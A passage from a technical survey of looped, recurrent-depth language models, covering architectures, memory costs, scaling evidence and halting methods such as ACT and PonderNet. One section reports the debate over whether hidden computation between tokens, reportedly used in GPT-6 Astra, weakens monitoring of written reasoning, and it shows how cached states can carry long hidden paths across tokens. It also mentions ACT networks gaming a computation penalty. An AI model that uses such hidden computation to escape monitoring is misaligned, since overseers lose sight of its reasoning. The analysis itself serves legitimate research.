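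McLeish and colleagues found that converting an existing model took far less training than starting from scratch. They estimated that a looped model with random initial weights would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up with one made from Llama layers. The Nanbeige laboratory, however, found training from scratch significantly better. The two findings can both be true, because a head start matters little to a developer who is going to train on 28 trillion tokens anyway. In a long training run, the layers also have time to adapt to repetition from the beginning.

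### Which models can run for longer

A model with recurrent depth can spend more computation on a hard question only if its number of iterations can still change after training:

| Model | Repeated layers | Iterations | Layer applications per token | Number at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 of 8 | 32 | 132 | variable |
| Converted TinyLlama | 8 of 16 | 32 | 264 | variable |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | all 48 | 4 | 192 | one to four, worse beyond |
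| Nanbeige4.2-3B | all 22 | 2 | 44 | fixed |
| Loopie, 20 billion | all 27 | 2 | 54 | fixed |

The layer counts are only a rough guide to what each model can compute. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) cautions that running shared layers several times is not equivalent to having that many separate layers.

A programmer could run Nanbeige4.2 or Loopie for a third iteration, but training only required a useful answer after exactly two. Under Gladstone and colleagues' definition, these two models, like an ordinary transformer, cannot think for longer about a single prediction. Huginn and the converted models can, and so can Ouro within its limit.

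Practical drawbacks of variable depth help explain the fixed designs. After Ouro's main training, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Software for fast generation is designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. The team tried generating answers with all four passes and then training as if the model had stopped earlier, which did not help. Training with four passes throughout ran smoothly but did not improve the model either, possibly because such small models had little left to gain.

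Varying the number of iterations can also speed up a model. Huginn can draft the next few tokens with fewer iterations and then check them with more, reusing the states it has already computed.

### The cost in time and memory

Each iteration depends on the result of the previous one, so a token that goes through four iterations takes about four times as long to compute as one that goes through a single iteration.

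Memory is often the more serious problem. In a transformer, every attention layer computes two vectors for each token: a key, which helps determine how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a value, which the model adds to the later tokens' vectors according to that weight. The model stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a looped model, the state changes on each pass and so do the keys and values, so the cache grows with every iteration even though the weights take up no more space.

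For the larger Ouro model, the numbers are easy to work out. A key and a value have 2,048 numbers each, and the model stores one pair for each of its 48 layers in each of its four passes:

2 × 2,048 × 48 × 4 = 786,432 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, a text of 32,000 tokens needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 13 for a single pass. The weights need about 5 gigabytes.

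Even two passes can use too much memory for a laptop. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory for attention. Processing the prompt in smaller pieces allowed texts 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

The obvious remedy is to let the passes share one cache. Zhu and colleagues found that this fails while Ouro is reading a prompt, where it cost more than ten points on a set of school mathematics problems. While the model is writing, the outcome depends on which pass supplies the keys and values:

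| Cache while writing | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| All four passes | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Last pass only | 78.9 | 80.4 |
| Average of the four | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| First pass only | 18.7 | 8.4 |

Keeping only the last pass reduces the cache to a quarter with little loss in performance. Huginn generalizes this by giving each token a fixed number of cache slots and overwriting them when they run out. With 16 slots, iteration 17 overwrites what iteration 1 stored. Geiping and colleagues found no drop in performance on a conversation test or on school mathematics. The Nanbeige laboratory also tried a shared cache but consistently got smaller gains from looping, so it kept both caches.

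Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, avoid most of the delay as well as the extra memory. Their programming model keeps the full cache from the first loop only, with a short window of 64 tokens for later ones. It also changes what each loop receives:

input to loop r at token i = embedding of token i + state of token i − 1 after loop r − 1

By the time the model reaches token i, it has finished every loop for token i − 1. It can therefore run all the loops for token i in parallel, in about the time of a single pass. But this removes the main advantage of recurrent depth, because the newest token goes through the layers only once before the model predicts the next, while the other loops continue work on earlier tokens. In the researchers' tests, two loops were much better than one on programming tasks, but three or more made the model worse.

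### Paths from one token to the next

Sharing a cache across iterations also changes how deep the computation can get over a whole answer. With a separate cache for each iteration, iteration 3 of a new token reads what earlier tokens stored at iteration 3. Information can move up through the layers or across to a later token, but it cannot return to an earlier iteration. So in Huginn, information passes through at most 132 layers, however long the text is, unless it is written out as a token and starts again at the first layer.

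Suppose instead that Huginn runs 32 iterations with 16 slots. When it finishes a token, the slots contain the results of iterations 17 to 32. The first iteration of the next token then reads what the previous token stored at iteration 17:

token A, iteration 17 → token B, iteration 1 → … → token B, iteration 17 → token C, iteration 1

Each new token can add 16 iterations to the path. Across 100 written tokens, the path can reach 32 + 99 × 16 = 1,616 iterations, and none of the information has to pass through the words themselves. The path also grows with each token in Ouro when later tokens read only the last pass of earlier ones. In effect, the cache becomes a hidden state that the model carries from token to token, as an RNN does.

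A model may not use such a path. Both teams trained with separate caches and introduced sharing afterwards, so training never rewarded a long calculation across tokens. A model trained with a shared cache might learn to perform one. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes a model designed to send information from higher layers at one token to lower layers at later ones. This adds depth with almost no extra memory, but the model can no longer process all the tokens in parallel during training.

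### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. According to the post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information compared the method to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting the use of recurrence to keep the written reasoning readable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

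His statement limits the depth but doesn't confirm any loops, since a model with more ordinary layers than GPT-4 could also fit it. Kahn (2026), a Fortune news article on safety experts' objections to Astra's design, presents the loops as fact and reports that OpenAI researchers described their use as limited. Recurrent depth in Astra is therefore plausible, but the public evidence is a news report, not a description of the architecture. If the report is right, the number of iterations is probably small (the post's guess is three or four).

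Kahn also writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. This isn't true in general, since versions of both Ouro and Loopie write out their reasoning. Looping adds computation between tokens without reducing how many tokens the model can write.

The dispute is about whether this hidden computation makes the written reasoning less informative to people who monitor it for misbehaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI could limit depth now and still have a "dial" to turn up later. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argued that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low. On the other side, Pachocki said that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor for reasons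 unrelated to architecture, and the post argues that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. That argument is sound as long as the number of iterations stays fixed, and a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 gives little cause for alarm by itself. Greenblatt's concern is harder to dismiss, because Huginn learned to use a range of depths and can run at whichever one its owner chooses. The developers of Nanbeige4.2 and Loopie found little benefit in training with more than two iterations, so for now there may be less commercial pressure to add iterations than he fears.

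## How much additional iterations improve results

Huginn can run its core 4 or 64 times, but the extra iterations help only if they improve the answers. Published results seem to conflict. Some looped models match ordinary ones several times their size, while others get worse after the second loop. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments compare different things.

### What iterations can add in principle

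If the usual conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track cups through arbitrarily long shuffles or decide whether a path connects two points in an arbitrarily large graph. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can do both if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that repeating a block can supply the extra depth.

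The model can repeatedly merge the swaps in pairs, as a parallel scan does with updates, so a million swaps need only twenty rounds. Every round follows the same rule, so the same weights can carry out each one.

Some problems have no such shortcut. Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, the number of iterations for Rule 110 has to grow much faster than the logarithm of the number of rows.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that k layers run L times performed almost as well as kL separate layers on adding numbers, following pointers and synthetic school mathematics, all of which repeat similar steps. In theory, a repeated block can imitate any stack of layers by holding the weights of every layer side by side and using a counter to switch on the right ones at each iteration. But imitating 24 different layers this way would need a block about 24 times as large as one layer, which saves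 no weights and wastes a lot of arithmetic. Repetition is efficient only if the task needs the same few operations again and again.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Experiments on trained models address three separate questions:

| Question | What differs | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|
| Does training with more iterations help? | iterations in training and in use | number of weights |
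| Does a trained model gain from running longer? | iterations in use | the weights themselves |
| Is looping a good use of computation? | looped or ordinary design | arithmetic per token |

### Training with more iterations

Geiping and colleagues trained an ordinary model with as many parameters as Huginn on the same data. After 180 billion tokens, the ordinary model solved about 2 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and Huginn solved 9 to 10 percent. The gap was much smaller on a set of difficult science questions, where the ordinary model scored 27.0 percent and Huginn scored 29.2 percent. The comparison shows that the iterations help, but Huginn also did many times as much arithmetic per token.

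Zhu and colleagues report that their Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But the Ouro models pass through their weights four times, which takes roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 and 10.4 billion weights, respectively. Ouro therefore saves memory for weights, but not computation.

A small experiment in *Beyond Memorization* (Rodkin, Orel and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer idea of how many reasoning steps the iterations add. The network sees successive rows of on-and-off cells, like those of Rule 110, and has to work out the rule that produces them. There are about 4.3 billion possible rules, and the test rules never appeared in training. A four-layer transformer predicted the next row correctly 95 percent of the time. When it had to skip a row and predict the one after, its accuracy fell to 40 percent,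 and for rows further ahead it was below 25 percent.

Adding layers helped a great deal, but making the network wider barely helped. Letting the network repeat its layers, with Graves's method for choosing the number of updates, allowed it to predict about one row further ahead. A version that wrote out the intermediate rows was nearly perfect up to four rows ahead, though it was trained on examples that showed those rows.

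More iterations in training can also do harm. Yang and colleagues trained versions of LoopCoder-v2, their programming model with 7 billion parameters, with one to four loops, and ran each with the number it had trained with. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Loops | Repairs to real software | Programming contests | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
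| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 34.3 |

They argue for stopping at two loops. Each token receives the previous token's state, which lets the loops run in parallel but creates a mismatch, and they blame the decline on this mismatch. It is about equally large at every loop, while each loop adds less improvement than the one before, so at some point the mismatch should outweigh the improvement.

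The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper compares the mismatch, measured as a distance between states, with the improvement, measured as a change in predicted probabilities, although the two have different units. If the explanation is right, we can infer little from the collapse at three loops about models that loop in the ordinary way. LoopCoder-v2 also gained far more on the contest problems from writing out its reasoning, which raised the two-loop version's score from 35.4 to 62.3 percent.

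### Running Huginn for longer

Huginn can answer the second question because its weights stay the same while the number of iterations varies. Geiping and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions and report these percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (SciQ) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 25 |
| Easier science exam questions | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 25 |
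| Harder science exam questions | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 | 25 |
| How a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 25 |
| Many academic subjects (MMLU) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 25 |

Doubling the iterations from 4 to 8 greatly improved accuracy on most of these tests, while doubling from 16 to 32 barely changed it. On every task, accuracy was flat at first, then rose, then flattened again, and the rise came later for harder tasks. Huginn solved no school mathematics problems with one iteration and between 35 and 42 percent of them with 32, depending on the rule for matching answers.

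Between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, Huginn's score on school mathematics rose about fourfold with 32 iterations of its core but stayed at zero with one iteration. All of this improvement therefore depended on repeating the core.

Huginn's training used an average of about 32 iterations, so most of this improvement is not depth extrapolation. Running the model for only four iterations cuts its computation short. The gains from going beyond the iterations used in training are small. A version of Huginn with averaged weights scored 47 percent on school mathematics with 64 iterations, its best reported score, but training occasionally used that many too.

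### Ouro beyond four iterations

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, a different group from LoopCoder-v2's, measured how far Ouro declines beyond its four trained passes and tried to prevent the decline with a method they call STARS. They compared the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro with two versions that they had trained further on 400,000 mathematics problems. The average scores on five sets of mathematics problems were:

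| Version | 2 passes | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Further training, ordinary method | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Further training with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

To find the cause, they trained tiny single-layer looped models to add four-digit numbers in four iterations. Where the model rescaled its state mattered most. If the block added its output to the state without rescaling the sum, the state kept growing, and accuracy lasted somewhat beyond four iterations before collapsing. If the block rescaled the sum, the state stayed within bounds but often settled at a value that gave wrong answers. Drawing the number of iterations at random in training helped a good deal, but penalizing the change from one state to the next did not.

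STARS combines random iteration counts with a penalty on instability. Suppose the state is at a fixed point and something shifts it by a small amount δ. One iteration turns the shift into roughly Jδ, where J is the matrix of the block's slopes at that point. The shift dies out if all of J's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. This is a weaker demand than the one Bear and colleagues made, that no single iteration may stretch any difference. For example, the matrix

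J = (0.5, 10; 0, 0.5)

has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but it turns the shift (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is ten times as long. Repeated often enough, it still shrinks every shift to nothing. STARS leaves such steps open to the network, in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

Computing the eigenvalues of a matrix this large is impractical, so STARS multiplies a random vector by J once or twice and penalises the length of the result. This estimate is rough, but on average it moves training in the right direction.

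With STARS, the small addition model was 100 percent accurate at every number of iterations. On the mathematics problems, Ouro's accuracy still fell with extra passes, though by less. Eight passes were probably within the range used in training, since STARS drew between 1 and 16 iterations, yet Ouro did better with four. One likely reason is that Ouro had already trained on trillions of tokens with four passes, and 400,000 problems may be too few to change its behaviour.

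One Ouro result does keep improving past the four passes used in training. Zhu and colleagues found that the model gave fewer harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests as the number of passes increased.

### Stability without improvement

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested more directly whether stability makes a language model safe to run for longer. They built small looped models, with about 140 million parameters, in which a single number ρ sets how much of the old state each iteration keeps. Leaving out the nonlinear part, the update is

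sᵣ₊₁ = ρsᵣ + Be

where e is the encoded input and B a table of weights. If ρ is below 1, the effect of the starting state fades. If ρ is exactly 1, the state keeps everything and adds to it.

The models trained with 8 iterations on average and at most 16, then were tested with up to 128. Perplexity stayed steady far beyond the trained range when ρ was 0.25, but when ρ was 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose. Only ρ differed between the models, so this is better evidence than a comparison of Ouro with Huginn, which differ in many ways.

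Once the state settles, however, further iterations give the same prediction, so perplexity stays steady rather than improving. For full depth extrapolation, the model must still have useful computation to do after the trained number of iterations, and ordinary text may rarely require it.

### Problems longer than those in training

Longer problems do require more computation from Chen's small networks. On the graph task, his first network succeeded on paths of eight links, but training had already used five to eight iterations, so this was not depth extrapolation. A network twice as wide got 84 percent right on paths of ten links, where guessing would get 50 percent. At one link per iteration, those paths need at least ten iterations, so the wider network did gain from running longer than in training.

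The second task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as !((T & F) | (!(T | F))), where T and F stand for true and false. Chen trained the network on up to eight levels of nesting with 4 to 16 iterations. Its accuracy stayed above 90 percent at 14 levels, and running it for 24 iterations did not lower accuracy. The results were weaker on the family relationships in shuffled sentences. The network was trained on chains of up to five relationships. It was right about two thirds of the time on chains of six and seven, and close to guessing on chains of nine. Running it for more iterations than in training neither helped nor hurt.

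Chen also compared these networks with transformers that had separate layers and at least four times as many parameters. On graph paths longer than those in training, the looped network averaged 75 percent accuracy and the ordinary transformer 57 percent. On the other two tasks, the ordinary transformer was up to two points better. Looping therefore clearly helped only where the architecture forced the network to take one step at a time.

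Whether a network learns to use late iterations also depends on which iterations' answers are graded during training. Chen normally graded only the final answer. When he instead graded the answer after every iteration, the wider network's accuracy on paths of ten links fell from 84 percent to chance. Giving the intermediate answers a weight of only a tenth had the same effect.

The reason is visible in the first iteration, when a network cannot yet determine whether two points twelve links apart are connected. Without other clues, it would be right half the time. Networks whose answers were scored at every iteration during training were right 65 to 69 percent of the time. They had probably learned to guess from clues such as the number of links in the graph, and this seems to have displaced the slower method.

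Ouro is also trained on its prediction after every pass, and Chen's result suggests that this might discourage long calculations. Nobody has tested this on Ouro, and the result may not carry over, because early guesses are more useful in ordinary text, where most words are easy to predict, than in Chen's graphs.

### The value of one iteration

The third question requires a fair comparison with an ordinary model. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares models that all run 20 layers per token. The middle 16 are either separate layers or a smaller block repeated two, four or eight times, with two unrepeated layers before them and two after. At the same width, all four designs do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token.

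They trained 116 models of different sizes and fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of prediction error:

L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

N₁ is the number of weights that the model uses once, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of iterations and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. One of these, φ, measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ were 1, running a block r times would be as good as having r separate blocks, and if it were 0, repeating the block would not help. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95 percent range of 0.41 to 0.53.

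A block that runs four times is therefore worth 4^0.46, or about 1.9 separate blocks. Applied to their four designs, the formula gives the values in the fourth column. The last column shows how much worse the looped models predict text than the best ordinary model for the same training computation:

| Iterations | Different layers | Layers run | Worth in different layers | Increase in perplexity |
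|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 | 3–6% |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 | 5–8% |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 | 9–13% |

In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four iterations predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The gap remained in a check with about 20 times the compute of the main experiment's largest training run, where the model with four iterations was still about 6 percent worse.

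The value of an iteration also depends on the training method. Schwethelm and colleagues tried a shortcut like Huginn's, backpropagating through only the later iterations, which reduced computation by about 30 percent. They used the saved computation to train on more text, and the models predicted better as a result. But φ fell to 0.38, so each iteration became less useful, probably because the early ones no longer received a direct training signal.

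Another change, giving the model two parallel copies of the state that it mixes between iterations, raised φ to 0.65. Models with two iterations then sometimes matched the ordinary ones, although the ordinary ones did not get the same improvement.

### Matching weights as well as computation

A looped model in this comparison has fewer weights than an ordinary one, which could explain why it does worse. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, removes that difference by using mixture-of-experts models, where extra experts add weights without adding arithmetic per token.

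One of its ordinary models has 12 layers, each with vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts. The looped version runs the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layers per token. To offset the extra computation, the researchers shorten the vectors to 1,056 numbers. This reduces the number of weights in each layer, so they raise the number of experts to 288. Compared with the ordinary model, the looped model does 2.9 percent more arithmetic, has 0.4 percent more weights and needs nearly the same memory for its key-value cache.

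They used this matching for each of the following models, so a model that runs more layers also has narrower ones:

| Design | Layers run | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 12 | 1.945 |
| 18 different layers | 18 | 1.954 |
| 12 layers, middle six run twice | 18 | 1.926 |
| 12 layers, middle six run three times | 24 | 1.939 |
| 12 layers, middle six run four times | 30 | 1.936 |

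Running the middle layers twice gave the best result. The model with 18 different layers did worse than the one with 12, so depth alone doesn't explain the benefit of looping. The researchers suggest that a shared layer is easier to train because it receives a correction from each run. However, they trained each model only once, and the difference between looping three times and four times is too small to mean much.

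In larger models, with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reached the same loss with 7 to 10 percent less computation at the smaller of two training budgets, and with 15 to 18 percent less at ten times that budget. The reduction in computation may not save time, though, because the looped model has to run 50 percent more layers in sequence.

This result is consistent with the loss that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, because they removed weights from the looped model and *SMELT* restored them. Lee and colleagues, whose results *SMELT* summarises, looped mixture-of-experts models without restoring the weights, and their models predicted text worse than ordinary ones. But the design that performs better at matched compute always runs its middle layers twice. It is a better way to build a model with a fixed amount of computation, but it gives no reason to expect that a third run would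 help on a hard question.

### Stored knowledge and reasoning

In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters holds about 350 megabytes of facts, however many iterations it runs. This is unsurprising, because learned facts are stored in the weights, and more iterations don't add weights.

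The looped models were much better at tasks that combine facts. To answer where a book's author was born, for example, a model must first identify the author and then look up the birthplace. In an ordinary stack, the layers that store the birthplace may come before the layer that identifies the author, so the model has already passed them when it needs them. A looped model goes through the same layers again and can look up the birthplace on the next iteration.

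Huginn shows the same contrast when set beside an ordinary model that used about as much computation. OLMo-2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does nearly the same arithmetic per token in training as Huginn, and one of its saved versions had also seen about 800 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues list the scores of both:

| Benchmark | OLMo-2, 32 billion | Huginn, 3.5 billion, 32 iterations |
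|---|---|---|
| Many academic subjects (MMLU) | 59.5 | 31.4 |
| Harder science exam questions | 54.7 | 38.2 |
| How a scene continues | 79.9 | 65.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 17.7 | 23.2 |

Huginn does much worse than the other model on questions that need broad knowledge, but better on mathematics and programming. The two models were trained on different texts, so their designs explain only part of these differences. A model that has seen more code will write better programs.

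The contrast is weaker in comparisons with tighter controls. *SMELT* found savings of 20 percent on code, 17 percent on mathematics and science, and 15 percent on knowledge-rich texts. Looping helped in all three areas, but the looped models had as many weights as the ordinary ones. In the largest models, scores on symbolic problem solving improved by 1.9 points more than the lower loss alone would predict, while scores on world knowledge improved by only 0.1 points more than predicted.

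Schwethelm and colleagues could not confirm an advantage in reasoning. Their looped models trailed ordinary models on knowledge and reading, while differences on mathematical word problems were no larger than the variation between training runs. Their models may have been too small to reason well with any design. The limit on stored knowledge is therefore better established than the gain in reasoning, at least when both kinds of model get the same amount of computation.

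### What the iterations do inside

Blayney and colleagues found that Huginn and a converted Llama model quickly approach a fixed point on most tokens. Each layer in the block settles at its own value, so with further iterations the state repeats the same cycle and attention reads from the same tokens each time. Ouro's states keep drifting instead, and after many more iterations than in training, its layers no longer do what they did before.

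Within a single iteration, the layers go through much the same stages as those of a whole ordinary model. The early layers gather information from other tokens, the middle layers build a representation that is useful for answering questions, and the late layers turn it into a prediction. The next iteration repeats these stages. In Ouro, which has no separate closing layers, the first layers of each iteration after the first undo part of the prediction that the previous iteration prepared.

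In Huginn, the middle of this process improves with repetition. Blayney and colleagues trained probes on the model's internal states to pick the right answers to science questions. The probes became much more accurate over roughly the first ten iterations and then stopped improving, which is consistent with the way Huginn's test scores level off.

In the *SMELT* models, the second run of the layers mainly reinforces the first. Attention heads are the parallel units that determine which earlier tokens the model reads. For a given head, 56 to 66 percent of the eight most important tokens were the same in both runs, compared with only about 30 percent for two different heads.

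Sometimes the second run does pick up new information. In one test, the model had to close a series of nested brackets after seeing solved examples. On the first run, the most important attention head put 60 percent of its attention on the first token, which carries no information, and 24 percent on the solved examples. On the second run, it put 2 percent on the first token and 85 percent on the examples.

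The extra iterations seem to work more like gradual refinement than like a chain of thought with one step per iteration. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched Huginn for hidden reasoning steps. If the model solved (3 + 4) × 2 step by step, the intermediate result 7 should appear in its states before the final 14. They translated the states into words at each layer and tracked how highly the model ranked the intermediate and final results, but found little sign of this order. The results also varied with the layer and the translation method. In their tests, more iterations improved the answers only slightly, and Huginn remained far worse than models that write out their steps.

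Huginn may compute a 7 even though none can be read from its states, since a state can hold a number in a form that no output layer recognises. On ordinary questions, there is good evidence that Huginn's first dozen or so iterations improve the answer, but little evidence that they do so by reasoning in steps.

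## Deciding when to stop iterating

Huginn stops improving after about a dozen iterations on many questions, and Ouro usually gets worse after its fourth pass. Giving every input the same number of iterations wastes computation on easy ones, may cut hard ones short, and can lead to overthinking. Researchers have therefore looked for a good halting rule, which decides when to stop iterating. The rule can't depend on the right answer, because that isn't available when the model is in use.

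### Adaptive Computation Time

The method that Graves introduced in 2016, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT), adds a halting unit to an RNN. After each update on an input, the unit turns the new state sₙ into a halting probability:

hₙ = σ(W sₙ + b)

W and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each input, the network follows these steps:

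1. Update the state, then compute an output and a halting probability from it.
2. Add the halting probability to a running total. If the total is below 0.99, go back to step 1 with the same input.
3. Give every update except the last a weight equal to its halting probability. The last update gets the remainder, which brings the sum of the weights to exactly 1.
4. Average the outputs with these weights to get the final output, and average the states in the same way to get the state for the next input.

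Suppose the halting probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, and the outputs are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Update | Halting probability | Running total | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The network stops after the third update and outputs 0.54. The third halting probability only has to bring the total above 0.99, and the third update's weight is the remainder, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The threshold is slightly below 1 because σ never reaches 1, so a threshold of 1 would force at least two updates on every input.

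Averaging makes sense only if a mixture of two states is itself a meaningful state. Graves gives several reasons to expect this, including that the weights tend to concentrate on a single update as training goes on.

Without a price on computation, the network would run for as long as it could. Graves therefore adds a penalty to the prediction error:

τ(N + R)

N is the number of updates, R is the remainder, and τ is a number the developer chooses. In the example, N + R is 3.2. The sum includes R because N is a whole number, which a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the same, so N alone provides no useful gradient for training. But if the first halting probability rises from 0.3 to 0.35, R falls from 0.2 to 0.15. Training to reduce R therefore raises the early probabilities until the total reaches the threshold one update sooner.

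At that point the penalty jumps. If the second probability rises to 0.69, the total reaches 0.99 after two updates. N drops from 3 to 2 while R rises from 0.01 to 0.7, so N + R falls from 3.01 to 2.7. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a similar jump for a different set of probabilities. Graves ignores the jumps in training.

He also tried penalising the expected number of updates, but the networks learned to keep that number low while still making many updates. They set the first halting probability just below the threshold and the following ones to zero, then stopped much later. With a probability of 0.98 at the first update and a stop at the tenth, the expected number is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network makes ten updates. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks made its values so large that it dominated the average.

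### What Graves found

On the odd-or-even task with 64 numbers, networks without ACT were wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. ACT also reduced the error from about 20 percent to almost zero on a task that chains logical operations, and from about 12 to 6 percent on sorting, though the best sorting networks did roughly nine times as much computation.

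The number of updates also increased with the difficulty of the input. On addition problems, it grew in proportion to the number of digits, and the most efficient networks used about one update per digit.

ACT barely improved predictions on Wikipedia text, but the network made its few extra updates where computation was useful, rather than wherever it was likely to be wrong. It made more of them at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, where a new phrase begins. It made no extra updates on ID numbers, even though it predicted them badly. The digits were essentially random, so further computation could not help.

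The main difficulty was choosing τ. Graves trained 20 networks for each of many values, and their behaviour was quite sensitive to τ. If τ was too high, the networks made one update per input and worked like ordinary RNNs. If it was low, networks that solved the task equally well differed widely in how many updates they used. There is no obvious way to weigh a computing step against a prediction error, so the only way to find a good value is to try many.

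It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from letting the network choose its number of updates. Fojo and colleagues later solved the odd-or-even and addition tasks by presenting every input a fixed number of times, so the extra updates themselves must account for much of the improvement.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, gave the halting probability a different meaning. Their λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then

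pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁)

The same three numbers now give a distribution over stopping times:

| Step | λ | Probability of getting this far | Probability of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The remaining 0.21 belongs to later steps. At inference time, the network draws a random number at each step to determine whether to stop, and gives the answer from the step where it stops, without averaging answers across steps.

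In training, the network runs until the stopping probabilities add up to more than 0.95, and the total loss is

L = Σ pₙ L(y, ŷₙ) + β KL(p ‖ g)

Here y is the right answer and ŷₙ is the network's answer at step n. The first part averages the errors of the individual answers, whereas ACT measures the error of the averaged answer. Suppose the right answer is 0.5 and two equally likely steps give 0 and 1. ACT's average is 0.5, so it has no error, but PonderNet counts the errors at both steps. Any step at which the network might stop therefore has to produce a good answer.

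The second part replaces the penalty on steps. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are the same. The distribution g describes a process that has the same probability of stopping at every step. If that probability is 0.2, the process stops after one, two or three steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and runs for five steps on average. The developer can therefore set a typical number of steps instead of the size of a penalty. Because g gives every number of steps some probability, the network also continues to do some longer runs during training.

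On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. When g averaged ten steps, PonderNet settled at about three steps. It failed only when g averaged about one step, while ACT worked with just a few values of τ. The comparison did not vary PonderNet's other setting, β, which stayed at 0.01.

Banino and colleagues then trained both methods on inputs with up to 48 nonzero numbers and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and increased its steps from about three to five, while ACT did no better than guessing. So, at least on this small task, a learned halting rule can extend computation on problems harder than any in training.

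"PonderNet: Learning to Ponder" also tested a transformer on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question-answering tasks, and it solved all 20 with either PonderNet or ACT. The average error was 0.15 percent with PonderNet and 0.29 percent with ACT, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. PonderNet's clearer advantage was that it used 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for ACT.

Training with PonderNet has to consider every possible stopping point, so the number of combinations multiplies when a model makes many halting decisions in a row. Three decisions with ten possible stops each have a thousand combinations. Banino and colleagues suggest making one decision for the whole input, but a language model may need far more computation for some tokens than for others.

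### Halting one token at a time

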